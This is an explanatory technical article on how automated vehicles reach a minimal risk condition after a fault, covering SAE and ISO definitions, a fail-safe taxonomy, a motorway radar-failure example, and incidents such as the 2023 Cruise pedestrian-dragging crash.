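# Reaching a safe state in automated driving: how the vehicle, its operators and its surroundings share responsibility

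## What an automated vehicle does when it cannot continue

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus whose own equipment can do all the driving for at least part of a trip, without anyone watching the road. Robotaxis already carry passengers this way in the western United States and in China.

Automated driving equipment sometimes fails or meets conditions its makers did not build it for, such as a flooded road or roadworks with improvised signs. In an ordinary car, the driver is already holding the wheel when this happens and deals with it. In an automated vehicle, the part that has failed may be the one doing the driving, and the nearest person able to help may be reading in the front seat or sitting in a control room in another city. Reducing the risk then depends partly on the vehicle, partly on a driver or remote operator, and partly on other road users, the road itself, and the police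 and recovery crews who arrive afterwards.

### The driving task and the levels of automation

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

The driving task, in this vocabulary, covers what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS, because it acts only briefly and leaves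 the driving to the driver.

Every ADS below the highest level works only within an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which its maker designed it. One ODD might be slow motorway traffic in fair weather with good lane markings. The limits of an ODD are less sharp than the definition suggests. SAE International gives the example of a system that needs visible lane lines. Where the lines have faded for a short stretch, the system continues by using a digital map or following the car in front. When the lines disappear again, for longer, it asks a person to take over. Similarly, a rain shower may pass before it affects the system, or it may become too heavy for the sensors to work properly.

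Six levels, from 0 to 5, sort automation features by who does what. Levels 2 to 5 matter most here.

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who performs the fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers, brakes and accelerates; the driver watches the road and supervises | The driver | Limited |
| 3 | The ADS | The fallback-ready user, who becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4 | The ADS | The ADS | Limited |
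| 5 | The ADS | The ADS | Unlimited |

A Level 2 feature is therefore not an ADS, however capable it feels from the driver's seat. At Level 3, the person in that seat need not watch the road but must respond to a take-over request, which is the ADS's signal to resume driving. (SAE International's term is "request to intervene".) Experiments can measure how quickly people do this. At Level 4, nobody has to respond, and the people on board are passengers. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) places the cars of the American robotaxi company Waymo at this level.

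The third column shows who is expected to perform the fallback, but gives little indication of whether that person will do it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the fallback-ready user. The levels also reflect intent, since manufacturers assign them according to what they intend a feature to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level.

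A newer edition of J3016 seems to have appeared this autumn. A reseller's catalogue lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September, as the current revision, with 52 pages instead of 41 and a reworded summary of Level 5. ISO publishes the 2021 text under its own number as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, and the catalogue entry marks that version as due for revision. ISO's 2024 standard for stopping manoeuvres builds on the 2021 wording of the terms below.

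### Fallback, manoeuvre and stopped condition

Fallback is the response when the ADS cannot continue driving, either because of a relevant failure or because the vehicle is leaving its ODD. Under SAE International's definition, a person who responds may choose "to either perform the DDT or achieve a minimal risk condition", where DDT means the dynamic driving task. If the ADS responds instead, it can only achieve a minimal risk condition.

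A fallback does not have to end with the vehicle stopping. SAE International describes a Level 3 traffic-jam feature that reaches a crash scene and issues a take-over request, after which the user steers around the wreckage and drives on. But when a Level 4 vehicle has a serious failure in a city centre, the ADS switches on the hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

SAE International defines a minimal risk condition (MRC) as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring the vehicle after the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Because the definition requires only reduced risk, which is a weaker standard than safety, a car stopped in a live traffic lane can meet it.

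J3016 does not define the manoeuvre that brings a vehicle to the minimal risk condition. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) calls it a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), a manoeuvre by an ADS "while performing the DDT fallback to attain the minimal risk condition". So a person who pulls over manually is performing a fallback but not an MRM. The standard classifies MRMs by whether they end in a traffic lane or on the road shoulder. The simplest is a straight stop, and the next adds steering to keep the car in its lane as it slows.

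Under ISO's rules, an ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself once an MRM has begun, so even a brief fault can leave a car standing until someone attends to it. ISO also allows the manoeuvre to break traffic rules, for instance by stopping in a lane, where that lowers the risk. A pause that the ADS can handle within its ODD, such as waiting for conditions to change, does not count as an MRM.

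Many vehicles have a simpler backup for when the ADS is too badly damaged to carry out any manoeuvre. This function, which SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, is separate from the ADS and brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. The stop looks the same to a driver behind as one made by an MRM, and at Level 3 the distinction between the two is unclear. If the user ignores a take-over request, SAE International treats the resulting automatic stop in the lane as failure mitigation, while ISO includes the user's failure to respond among the events that can start an MRM.

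### Why switching off is not enough

Cutting the power to a table saw makes it less dangerous, because the blade stops within seconds and nobody is relying on it to keep turning. For machines like this, shutting down is a sensible response to almost any fault.

Something has to keep steering and watching the road until the car stops. If the driving system shuts down at 130 km/h, the car keeps travelling at 36 metres per second. A car 1.85 metres wide, in the middle of a lane 3.75 metres wide and pointing one degree away from straight ahead, drifts sideways at about 0.6 metres per second and crosses the lane line after a second and a half.

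Braking as hard as possible is not a general solution either, because other vehicles are following. ISO describes the aim of an MRM as stopping in the safest achievable way, not the quickest. The time and distance needed depend heavily on speed. The braking distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop, a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h stops within 4 metres, in less than 1.5 seconds. The car at 130 km/h, 6.5 times as fast, needs nine seconds and 163 metres, about 42 times the distance.

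BSI, the British standards body, draws the same contrast in its vocabulary of automated driving. *Minimal risk condition* (2023) describes a vehicle on a highway with a minor sensor fault, which might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might instead halt at once. The shuttle's response is close to switching the system off, while the highway vehicle must keep driving with faulty equipment until it can stop safely.

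### Three parties and one job

Compensation is everything anyone does to bring the risk back down after an automated vehicle develops a fault or reaches a limit. It covers more than fallback, which ends once a person is driving or the vehicle has reached its minimal risk condition (MRC). A lorry driver who changes lane to avoid a stranded car is compensating, and so is the crew that tows the car away.

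The vehicle, its operators and its surroundings can all contribute to reaching a safe state. The vehicle comprises the ADS and the brakes, steering, power supply and lights it depends on. The operators are the people with a role in running the vehicle, whether as a driver, a fallback-ready user, or a remote operator who either drives the vehicle over a radio link or advises the ADS. The surroundings are everything else, including other road users, the road and its equipment, the weather, and police, fire and road crews. SAE International's scheme also has three "primary actors", but they are the human user, the automation system and the rest of the vehicle, so it does not include the surroundings.

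SAE International advises against the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle relies on anyone outside it. It calls systems that do rely on outsiders "cooperative rather than autonomous". A companion document, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), describes how vehicles, pedestrians' devices and traffic signals might exchange messages about their positions and what they are about to do. It includes a disclaimer that nothing in it should suggest that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe. That may well be right for ordinary driving, but a car that has just lost a sensor needs simpler help from its surroundings, such as a gap in the traffic and a shoulder to stop on.

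Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, also conclude that outside assistance appears indispensable, at least while privately used automated cars are being introduced. They asked what happens once the car has stopped, collecting nearly thirty reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) and working through how each might unfold. Because they used scenarios rather than records of real stops, their work shows where help could be needed but not how often.

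### The motorway example

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, in rain and moderate traffic. A Level 3 ADS is driving, and the person in the driver's seat is reading. The forward radar stops giving reliable data. The cameras still work, though the rain shortens their range, and the brakes, steering and power supply are working normally. The hard shoulder is one lane away.

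This case is ordinary. SAE International uses a Level 3 radar failure as an example of a system failure, and ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026) covers Level 3 "motorway chauffeur" systems, the type this car would have. Seven things must now happen.

1. Detect the fault. This falls almost entirely to the vehicle, for instance by checking the radar against the cameras. A fallback-ready user should notice a burst tyre from the way the car pulls, but a silent radar gives a reader nothing to feel. A remote operator could see the fault only if the car reports it. The cause matters too: Kröger and Brettin list sensor faults and heavy rain as separate reasons for an MRM, and rain passes while a broken radar stays broken.

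2. Decide what to do. The car could slow down and carry on for a while, hand over to the user, stop in its lane or make for the shoulder. In SAE International's example the ADS issues a take-over request and keeps driving for several seconds at falling speed; the user then chooses between driving on and stopping. At Level 4 the ADS would have to make the choice. ISO's standard leaves out both fault detection and the decision to start an MRM, on the ground that the industry has not agreed how to classify the triggering cases.

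3. Move. Whoever is driving must first match the speed to what the car can still see. If the cameras can pick out a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead, a car braking at 4 m/s² can stop in time only from about 100 km/h or less, even before allowing for any delay. Then it has to cross a lane. The ADS or the user can do the steering, and so could a remote driver, if the car has the equipment and the connection holds. Drivers in the next lane have to leave room.

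4. Stop, and stay stopped. The ADS or the user brakes, and the vehicle holds itself at a standstill. The road decides what kind of stop is possible. SAE International notes that some Level 3 features can reach an MRC automatically when the shoulder beside them is clear and cannot when there is no shoulder.

5. Be seen. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 200 metres. The vehicle can switch on its hazard lights, and the user can do so if it has not. A traffic control centre can close the lane on overhead signs, provided somebody has told it. After that the outcome depends on the people approaching.

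6. Be helped. The occupants may be hurt, frightened or tempted to step out into traffic. The car can place an emergency call, and a remote operator can talk to them and summon assistance. Only someone who travels to the spot can shield the car from traffic or attend to an injury.

7. Leave. Someone must establish whether the cause has gone. If it has, the car can rejoin the traffic; if not, it may be able to limp to a better place at reduced speed, or a recovery crew must take it away. In this car the user may simply drive off by hand. In a car with nobody able to drive, Kröger and Brettin expect a remote operator to judge the vehicle's health from the data it sends, which may be incomplete for the same reason that it stopped. They found that existing rules and standards say a good deal about reaching the stopped condition and very little about getting out of it.

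## When a stopped vehicle is safe and when it is not

A vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition (MRC) in any lane, provided it ends up stable and stopped. It is not necessarily safe there, and standards documents have differed on whether the MRC counts as a safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2022) found that a draft of ISO 21448, the standard on hazards caused by a system's limits rather than by faults, treated the two as the same. An ISO technical report on automated driving distinguished them, and Stolte and colleagues agree with that report.

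### Reduced risk and accepted risk

A safe state, in their definition, is one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, as in ISO 26262, the main standard on electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles. Calling a risk unreasonable presupposes a threshold for accepted risk. The minimal risk condition (MRC) is the condition in which the vehicle's safety mechanisms leave it. It includes no such threshold, so the remaining risk can be above or below the accepted level.

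A vehicle can also be safe while moving. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) uses an earlier definition by Reschka and Maurer, in which an automated vehicle is in a safe state while it drives "within its functional boundaries, especially with safe speed and adequate safety distances". Under this definition, stopping can take a vehicle out of a safe state.

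The threshold for unreasonable risk is harder to settle. The UN regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems and the EU's Level 4 rules treat risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025). For ordinary driving, regulators can compare crash rates. Comparing a car with a human driver is less helpful when the car has stopped because its radar failed, since a careful human driver doesn't rely on radar and would probably have kept driving.

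Whether a stopped vehicle is safe also depends on which harms count. ISO 26262 covers only physical injury caused by malfunctioning behaviour. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that this leaves out a car that stops as designed and blocks a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Nobody showed that any of these cases injured anyone, but the delays put people at risk and took up the crews' attention.

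The risk from a stopped vehicle can change over time. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. A car waiting in a queue poses little danger, but if its battery is flat when the queue clears, it becomes an obstacle that cannot move out of the way.

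Germany's implementing regulation for Level 4 vehicles, the AFGBV, requires that a vehicle be "immediately removed from the public traffic space" if its risk-minimal state leads to hazards to road safety or traffic flow, but it sets no threshold for how serious those hazards must be. Nolte and colleagues call this requirement contradictory because a risk-minimal state always leaves some risk. Read literally, the regulation requires the removal of every vehicle that correctly reaches a risk-minimal state.

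A more generous reading is that the drafters saw that even the least dangerous stop available may leave the vehicle somewhere too dangerous to stay. That is sound, but the rule needs a level of danger at which it starts to apply. The same regulation already has one for approving operating areas, where the authorities ask whether the vehicle would significantly endanger people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic. Applying that test to stopped vehicles would remove most of the contradiction.

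### Four classes of response to a fault

Stolte and colleagues wrote their taxonomy because engineers were using "fail-operational" and "fail-safe" in conflicting senses, often without defining them. They classify a system's behaviour by four criteria, in this order: whether a fault is present, whether the system remains in a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and how well it does so.

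They define the system's operability *o*(*f*) under a combination of faults *f* as 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing its function, and −1 otherwise. When the system still provides its function, they compare its available performance, *p*ₐ(*f*), with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, expected of a system with no faults. For an automated driving system (ADS), performance covers the trips it can offer and their quality, such as journey time and comfort.

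The table applies the four classes to the motorway example, in which a Level 3 car with a failed forward radar is driving at 130 km/h in the middle lane in rain.

| Class | Condition | The motorway car |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o*(*f*) = 1, *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | A second forward sensor covers the same range, and the trip continues at 130 km/h |
| Fail-degraded | *o*(*f*) = 1, *p*ₐ < *p*ₙₒₘ | The car slows to a speed that suits its cameras and continues |
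| Fail-safe | *o*(*f*) = 0 | The car crosses to the hard shoulder and stops, and the risk there is acceptable |
| Fail-unsafe | *o*(*f*) = −1 | The car continues at 130 km/h on cameras that see 100 metres, or stops where the risk is unacceptable |

In the degraded case, the cameras' 100-metre range limits the car to about 100 km/h, before allowing for delay. At 90 km/h it stops in 78 metres, which leaves 22 metres, or about 0.9 seconds, for the ADS to detect an obstacle and start braking. So 90 km/h might qualify as fail-degraded, but only if slower traffic in the middle lane does not create too much risk.

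A class such as "fail-safe" applies to one combination of faults, not to the car as a whole. A claim about the entire system is invalid if the designers have left even one combination uncovered, and 20 distinct faults can combine in more than a million ways.

The class also depends on which part of the vehicle is being classified. Stolte and colleagues give the example of an electronic steering system with two motors. When one motor fails, it applies no torque, which makes that motor fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the torque the application requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only enough to steer safely with reduced performance, the steering is fail-degraded. Similarly, when the user takes over from the ADS in a handover, the ADS gives up its function, and it counts as fail-safe only if the user actually drives.

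Stolte and colleagues' Level 4 example includes a backup called Safe Halt, from the German research project UNICARagil. During normal driving, the main software also produces an emergency path with a maximum speed for each point. A separate sensor system monitors the corridor along that path for obstacles. If the main software fails, Safe Halt drives the car along the path to a stopping point that the main software had already chosen. Stolte and colleagues classify the outcome as fail-safe, but they note in a footnote that they presume a proof that the minimal risk condition is a safe state, and that providing one for a given operational design domain needs further research. Engineers can therefore use the taxonomy to identify the condition a stop must meet to count as safe, but they need other evidence to show that a particular stop meets it.

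It has two other limits that matter for the motorway car. It treats faults as discrete events, and Stolte and colleagues themselves question whether that is practicable in complex real systems. It also assumes that the designers have fully dealt with technological limits, such as the effect of rain on a camera, which worsens gradually.

### The best stop available and the stop one should expect

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, criticizes SAE International's J3016 for a different reason. Under J3016, the MRC can vary with the failure, the ODD and the conditions at the time, and Smith argues that this merges two ideas. The *attainable* MRC is what the vehicle can achieve given the limits of the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the driving environment. The *expected* MRC is what it should achieve given the same limits, except those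 of the ADS.

Three of Smith's examples end with a Level 4 vehicle stopped in a live lane. In one, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car cannot physically reach the shoulder. In another, a blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road for everyone. In both cases, stopping in the lane is the attainable MRC and also the expected one, because a fully working ADS could do no better. In the third, a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the expected MRC is still the shoulder, so the ADS has failed even if nobody is to blame.

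Smith argues that without this distinction, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular. If the MRC is whatever stop an ADS can achieve, every ADS that reliably stops achieves it. Even a textbook Level 3 feature, designed only to halt in its lane when the user ignores a take-over request, would count as Level 4. If the expected MRC is fixed, the human has to achieve it at Level 3 and the ADS has to achieve it at Level 4. A fixed expectation also prevents a manufacturer from lowering the standard by building a worse system, because an ADS without an adequate backup power supply still has to meet it when the main supply fails.

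The argument seems right, though Smith concedes that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator might belong to either, particularly in a vehicle designed from the start for automation. In the clear case of the motorway car, the radar serves the ADS, the brakes and steering work, and the shoulder is one lane away. The expected MRC is therefore on the shoulder, and stopping in the middle lane would not meet that expectation.

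A stop can meet this expectation and still be unsafe. The car with the broken driveshaft performed as well as could be expected, but it may be standing in fast traffic at an unacceptable risk. The safe-state test assesses that remaining danger rather than the performance of the ADS, which Smith's test covers.

### Ranking the stops

Smith had also proposed a hierarchy of stops: in place, in an active lane, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder, in a car park and, finally, in front of a hospital emergency department. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, had begun work on the same problem in *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim paper that relates the stop to the environment and the state of the vehicle.

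Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) explain why one MRC is not enough in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*. A manufacturer can limit its safety argument to the ODD, but the argument holds only if the vehicle has ways to stay inside the ODD throughout its operation, and the MRC is one of them. Because systems degrade in many ways while driving, a vehicle needs a hierarchy of MRCs to match. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a study from Keio University, describes the levels in this hierarchy as depending on the surroundings and the time available.

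ISO's 2024 standard ranks stopping manoeuvres. Part 1 sets requirements and tests for the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2), and leaves the road-shoulder stop (type 3) to Part 2. The Keio researchers describe a conservative selection sequence in which the ADS gives the shoulder priority over the lane and generally avoids switching to a more complex manoeuvre once it has started. A car may thus abandon a shoulder stop and stop in its lane, but should not normally switch from an in-lane stop to a shoulder stop.

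Ranking stopping places by safety has exceptions, and one follows from ISO's definition of the shoulder as both a refuge for vehicles in trouble and a route for emergency vehicles past congestion. A car stopped on a narrow shoulder beside a traffic jam can block an ambulance even though it is clear of other traffic.

Driving to the shoulder also carries risk. The Keio researchers examined what a car with one lidar, eight radars and four cameras loses when its sensors fail completely. They grouped the dangers by whether they affect steering during lane changes, steering during both lane changes and lane keeping, or speed control. For instance, a car that loses its front-side camera can no longer detect the lane markings, which compromises even a simple in-lane stop. The researchers propose that the ADS place imaginary vehicles in the areas it can no longer see, then choose its manoeuvre from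 the time to collision and the time gap to everything around it, real or imagined. This reduced the risk of collision in three simulated motorway scenarios, but they did not test it on a road.

International rule-makers have so far left open where a vehicle should stop. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of a draft regulation on automated driving, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The draft uses the term "mitigated risk condition", a weaker term than "minimal". According to *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary from the rule-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed guidance explains that the requirements state when a vehicle must reach this condition but not where. Possible end states include stopping in a lane, on a shoulder, at a place off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

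The reporting rules have the same gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April paper in which SAE International noted that manufacturers need not report a successful stop in an unsafe location, and that the draft does not define such a location. The authorities would therefore hear about failed stops, but might not hear about successful stops in unsafe places.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

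On the evening of 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over while the pedestrian was underneath it.

The Cruise car travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph (11 km/h), according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Koopman and Widen recount that by the time it stopped, it had pinned the pedestrian almost entirely under its rear. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

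In a recall report to the US road safety regulator that November, Cruise said its software had classified the impact as a side collision and so made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this response. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had relied on video of the crash to inform regulators instead of telling them plainly about the dragging.

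The pull-over caused harm because the car was stationary after the first impact, and any further movement could only injure the pedestrian more. Staying put carried a risk from traffic behind, but for a few minutes that was plainly the lesser danger. A ranking based only on where the car stops would still count the pull-over as an improvement, since the side of the road is normally better than a traffic lane.

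Koopman and Widen say that Cruise tried to portray the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. They think a more defensive driving style might have avoided the first impact, but they mainly criticize the second movement, when the ADS lost track of the pedestrian and the car moved off before anyone or anything had established where that person was. A simple rule that a car which may have hit someone must not move until it has located them would have covered this case, without anyone having to foresee the exact crash.

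Analysts can still overlook a person under the car. The Keio study checks for vehicles and obstacles ahead, behind and in the neighbouring lanes, which is reasonable for a motorway lane change, but it has no category for this case.

### A live lane, a tunnel and a railway crossing

In a live motorway lane the danger builds with time, because every approaching driver has to notice the car and avoid it. Let *q* be the number of vehicles arriving per hour, *t* the time until someone removes the car, and *p* the small chance that any one arrival hits it. If *m* is the chance of a crash during the manoeuvre itself, the total chance of a crash is roughly

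*R* = *m* + *q t p*.

As an invented example, suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour approach a stopped car, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it in the lane or a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting it on the shoulder. After an hour in the lane, the chance of a crash is 1.2%. If moving to the shoulder with damaged sensors adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, moving lowers the overall risk for any stop longer than about five minutes. If it adds a 1 in 50 chance, the car should stay in its lane even if help takes an hour.

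The calculation treats all crashes as equally severe, which favours stopping in the lane, since running into a stationary car at motorway speed is usually worse than a sideswipe. It also shows that no fixed ranking can be right, because *q* may be a tenth as large at three in the morning, and a stop that was unacceptable in the afternoon may then be acceptable.

A tunnel may have no shoulder, and a fire or a second crash is harder to escape there. Satellite positioning does not work inside, and a radio link to a remote operator may not either. Stopping at once is therefore the wrong default in a tunnel, and it is often best to keep going. A car 800 metres from the exit, driving at 60 km/h, is out in 48 seconds. If a fault leaves the car able to sense its surroundings and steer, it is better to continue in a fail-degraded mode and stop outside. ISO's principle of the safest achievable stop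 allows this.

A railway crossing is not a safe place to stop, because a train cannot steer around the car and usually cannot stop in time. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in an incident registry, describes a case from 17 November 2026. A Waymo car became stranded on the tracks near a downtown station. With the warning lights flashing and the gates down, it reversed through a gate arm to get clear, damaging the barrier. The registry reports no collision with a train.

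Whatever had stopped the car on the crossing, staying there was more dangerous than breaking the barrier. The reasoning that lets a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) break traffic rules also supports damaging the barrier. But the better decision would have been to wait before the crossing. Drivers learn not to enter until there is space for them on the far side, and a car that follows this rule rarely has to break a barrier to avoid a train.

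### Driving only where a stop is within reach

The crossing rule can be extended to every road, so that a vehicle drives only where it could still reach an acceptable stop if something failed. Safe Halt does part of this by keeping an emergency path ready. *Precautionary Planning of Minimal Risk Maneuvers* (2023), a patent application published by the European Patent Office, describes a system that plans further ahead. While the ADS is still driving normally, the system determines the distance to the next point where the ODD ends, so that it can assess the road before that point and plan an MRM in time.

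How much service area this rule removes depends on how far a vehicle can travel after a fault. A car that can keep driving at 80 km/h for one more minute will cover about 1.3 kilometres. If lay-bys, exits or stretches of shoulder come every 500 metres, it can still use the whole road. But on entering a two-kilometre bridge with no shoulder, the same car would be two kilometres from the next place to stop, so the rule bars it from the bridge.

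A short closure can remove many trips. In a city divided by a river, a robotaxi company might have 70% of its customers on one bank and 30% on the other, with only bridges of this kind between them. If trips linked customers at random, 42% would cross the river (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The company could still serve every street in the city while turning away about two trips in five. Real trips are more local, so the loss would be smaller, but a map of the service area would not show it.

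The range of roads the car can use also depends on which faults the rule covers. A car with a failed radar can still travel a long way, but one with a broken driveshaft can only coast, and in slow, heavy traffic it may not get out of its lane. Covering every fault would rule out almost every road where stopping in the lane is unacceptable, so the designers have to choose which combinations of faults to plan for and accept some remaining risk from the others.

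They can recover some of the lost roads by changing what counts as an acceptable stop. On a city street with a 30 km/h limit, a stop in the lane is mostly a nuisance, so a slow urban service would give up little beyond tunnels, crossings and fast bridges. A company could also use a bridge only at quiet hours, or a road authority could build lay-bys. Nolte and colleagues explain that very cautious behaviour reduces mobility, and that developers have to balance the two. A passenger turned away at the bridge will usually cross it in another vehicle, so the comparison should include the risk of that trip.

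## Why compensation depends on all three parties

Even when a vehicle keeps to roads with good stopping places, someone or something has to carry out each step between a fault and a safe state. The simplest choice is the vehicle, because it is always there and its maker can test it in advance. The case for sharing the work rests on three premises:

1. Whether a vehicle is safe depends on its surroundings as well as its own condition.
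2. Some faults take away the vehicle's own means of acting.
3. Some remedies exist only outside the vehicle.

If all three hold, the vehicle cannot perform every critical step by itself, and an operator or the surroundings must supply what is missing.

### Testing the premises

Engineers already accept a version of the first premise. ISO 26262 defines a hazardous event as a hazard combined with an operational situation, so brake failure in a garage and brake failure on a mountain road count as different events. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to a combined state of the vehicle and its environment. It attributes such events to hardware and design faults, to limits in what the driving functions can perceive or do, which matter only in particular situations, and to trouble outside the vehicle, such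 as another driver's careless manoeuvre.

What the person in the car is doing matters too. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, considers an airbag that goes off without a crash. The bag hits the person even if the car is driving itself, but if the person is driving, it also distracts them from the road.

A defender of self-sufficiency can accept all this and still argue that the vehicle can observe its surroundings and plan for them. Pek (2020) takes this argument furthest in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*. Under Pek's method, the car carries out a planned movement only after verifying it and always has a fail-safe trajectory ready. That trajectory ends in an "invariably safe" set of states, where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

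This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the movements of other road users that the prediction allows for, and the prediction relies on traffic rules. It also depends on working sensors and brakes. In *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, Ackermann (2023) also cautions that, in earlier work by Pek and Althoff, the condition in which the car comes to rest is not inherently acceptable.

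The second premise concerns faults worse than the failed radar in the motorway example, which leaves the car able to steer and brake. Törngren and colleagues think designers can make most of the steering, braking and power supply fault-tolerant, but cannot make the car tolerate a flat tyre. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, in *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, consider the loss of all electrics and electronics, which a lightning strike or a deliberate electromagnetic pulse could cause. When an ordinary driver-assistance system fails, it notifies the driver and stops working. Schmid (2021) points out that this does not bring a highly automated car to a safe state, so its control system needs redundancy.

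Shared causes of failure weaken the natural objection that redundancy could make compensation by all three parties unnecessary. Suppose a control computer fails in one hour out of 10,000, and an independent backup is equally reliable. Both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the backup, both fail about once in a million hours.

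Törngren and colleagues raise two further problems. Duplicating complex driving software does not make it any easier to prove safe, and when two differently designed channels disagree, it is unclear which to follow. They found that the safety reports General Motors and Waymo had published by then described duplicate systems but gave little detail on how the vehicles resolve disagreements between those systems. Redundancy can make a total loss of control very rare, but whether it is rare enough depends on the accepted risk threshold.

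The third premise is the easiest to illustrate. No equipment on board can make a lorry in the next lane leave a gap, or tow the car away afterwards. A well-chosen operational design domain (ODD) can make such help unnecessary. For example, a shuttle that runs at 15 km/h on a closed campus can stop wherever it is and wait. But the shuttle still depends on its surroundings, because somebody had to close the campus to other traffic and set the speed limit before the fault occurred.

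Some of the help a car depends on exists only because somebody prepared it, such as a remote operator on duty, a recovery crew with the right equipment or a control centre that can close a lane. A manufacturer can't treat this help as a fixed condition to design around, as it can with friction between the tyres and the road. Someone who accepts all three premises could still resist the conclusion where help comes anyway. Drivers brake for a stopped car whatever stopped it, so a manufacturer could treat their behaviour as a fixed condition too, rather than as one party's share of the work.

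No single party can deal with the whole range of faults and places, but a particular stop may not need all three parties. The campus shuttle, for example, may need nobody for an hour.

### A model of hazards and remedies

In *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning*, Gleirscher and Kugele (2018) turned this kind of reasoning into a formal model that a car's planning software could use while driving. Their goal was for the vehicle to always be able to reach a "safest possible state", given the hazards in its current situation. They had outlined the project in a 2016 extended abstract, *Reaching Safe States in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, which covers the factors to consider when defining safe states and developing strategies for reaching them.

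The model starts with single hazards. At any moment, each hazard is in one of these phases:

- 0: the hazard is inactive.
- *e*: something has activated it.
- *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on: someone or something has mitigated it in one of several ways.
- *e*ₘ: it has contributed to a mishap, meaning harm, damage or loss.

A risk state lists the current phase of every hazard. A hazard with two possible mitigations has five phases, so three such hazards give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations.

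Actions move the car from one risk state to another. An endangerment, such as a sensor breaking, leads to a worse state, and a mitigation leads to a better one. Both can take place in the vehicle, in the driver or in the road environment, which is how the model brings in all three parties. (Gleirscher and Kugele have no remote operator, so their driver stands for the operators as a whole.)

"Better" and "worse" need a definition. For a single hazard the order is

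*e*ₘ ≺ *e* ≺ *m*ⱼ ≺ 0,

where *x* ≺ *y* means that *y* is better than *x*. One risk state is better than another if at least one hazard is in a better phase and every other hazard is in the same phase or a better one.

This order leaves many pairs of states unranked. For example, it does not rank a state in which the car has dealt with a sensor fault but not a software fault against one in which the reverse is true. It also does not rank two ways of mitigating the same hazard, such as switching to simpler driver assistance and handing over to the driver. To choose between them, the planner needs additional weights for how likely each step is to succeed, the resources it uses, and whether the possible mishaps are marginal, critical or fatal.

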